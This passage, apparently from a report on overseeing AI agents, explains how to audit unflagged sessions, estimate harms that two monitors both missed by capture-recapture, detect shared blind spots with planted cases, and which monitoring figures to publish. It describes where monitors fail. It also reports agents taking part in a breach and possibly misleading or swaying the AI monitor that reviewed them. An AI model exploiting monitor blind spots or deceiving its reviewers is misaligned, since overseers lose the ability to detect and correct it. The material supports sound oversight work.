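An audit can find rare problems sooner if it concentrates on sessions that scored just below the alarm threshold. Suppose the company can audit 100 unflagged sessions a day, and the two harmful sessions it misses each day are among the 10,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores. A daily sample of 100 from those 10,000 would include a missed session every 50 days on average, compared with about once in 14 years for a sample from all unflagged sessions. But a new kind of harm may score very low, so the company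 should still choose part of the audit at random from all unflagged sessions.

### Estimating what two monitors both missed

Comparing what two monitors find in the same activity can give an estimate of how much both missed. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate the size of an animal population by tagging some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch.

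Suppose one monitor reads the agents' chain of thought and finds 240 harmful sessions in a month, after reviewers have removed the false alarms. A second monitor reads network logs and finds 180, of which 144 are also on the first monitor's list. The first monitor therefore caught 144 of the second one's 180 finds, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all harmful sessions, the total was 240/0.8 = 300. The general formula is:

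*total* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of sessions each monitor found, and *m* is the number both found. Together the monitors found 240 + 180 − 144 = 276 different sessions, so they missed about 24. Random variation would typically shift the estimated total by at most about 14 in either direction.

The estimate depends on the monitors making independent mistakes. If some sessions are hard for both of them, their lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. Suppose the true total is 400, half of them easy to detect and half hard:

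| | Sessions | First monitor finds | Second monitor finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 180 | 160 | 144 |
| Hard | 200 | 60 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 400 | 240 | 180 | 150 |

The monitors again find 240 and 180 sessions, and the overlap rises only from 144 to 150. The formula now gives a total of 288, which implies 18 missed sessions, but the monitors actually missed 130. Sessions that neither monitor can detect are an even bigger problem, because they don't change any of the numbers in the formula.

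Monitors are likely to share blind spots when both are language models, and a monitor is likely to share them with the agent it reviews when the two are similar. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the Hugging Face breach, even though that model had taken part in it. The investigators noticed no lying in its analysis but wrote, "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' own reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

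Two monitors that use different evidence, such as network logs and users' complaints, are less likely to share blind spots. But if each specialises in a different kind of harm, they overlap too little and the capture-recapture estimate is too high. Planted cases help check for both problems. If one monitor misses 20 of 100 planted cases and the other misses 40, both should miss about eight of the same cases if their mistakes are independent. If both miss 16 of the same cases, the estimate is probably too low. Even if the planted cases show no such problem, the monitors may still share blind spots with the testers.

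### Failure signs and figures to publish

The results of these tests go out of date when the company changes its monitor, filters or agents. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has occasionally updated its filters without checking how many real cases they still let through. Rerunning the planted cases after each update would reveal any drop in that number. Charnock and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators work continuously inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. This would also reduce the temptation to choose easy tests.

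Between tests, the company can spot trouble in its routine figures. Suppose traffic grows from 1 million to 1.5 million sessions a day while alarms fall from 1,008 to 900. The alarm rate has dropped 40%, from about 10 to 6 per 10,000 sessions. The agents may have improved, the new customers may do simpler work, or the monitor may have stopped receiving some of the traffic. Checking the coverage and rerunning the planted cases would help distinguish these explanations.

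Review times also need careful interpretation. Reviewers who close most alarms in 20 seconds can't have read an hour of an agent's activity for each one, though some alarms may be obvious repeats. Planted cases show whether reviewers still recognise real problems at that speed.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor for each type of deployment, the share of planted attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. Results broken down by kind of attack would show attackers where the monitor is weakest, so a company could reasonably give them only to regulators and evaluators. The table lists several other figures and the signs of failure they would help reveal.

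| Failure sign | What may have gone wrong | Figure to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms fall while use rises | The monitor no longer receives or recognises some activity | Share of activity examined, by type of system, checked against an independent count |
| Reviewers close alarms in seconds | They approve sessions without reading them | Share of planted cases that reviewers recognise, and their median review time |
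| The company measures delay only from the alarm | The figure leaves out the time when nobody noticed the problem | Time from the first harmful action to the alarm, the review and the stop |
| Response times grow whenever alarms increase | The queue has reached its limit | Slowest tenth of response times, by time of day and week |
| The monitor flags most planted cases but few reach a person | Later filters discard real alarms | Share of planted cases that reach a person, and share contained in time |
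| The company never finds a case that its monitor missed | Nobody looks for one | Number of unflagged cases audited, number found bad and the 95% upper bound |
| Two monitors find almost exactly the same cases | They share blind spots | Each monitor's finds, their overlap and the evidence each one uses |
| Old test results appear beside a new monitor | Nobody has repeated the tests | Date and monitor version for every result |
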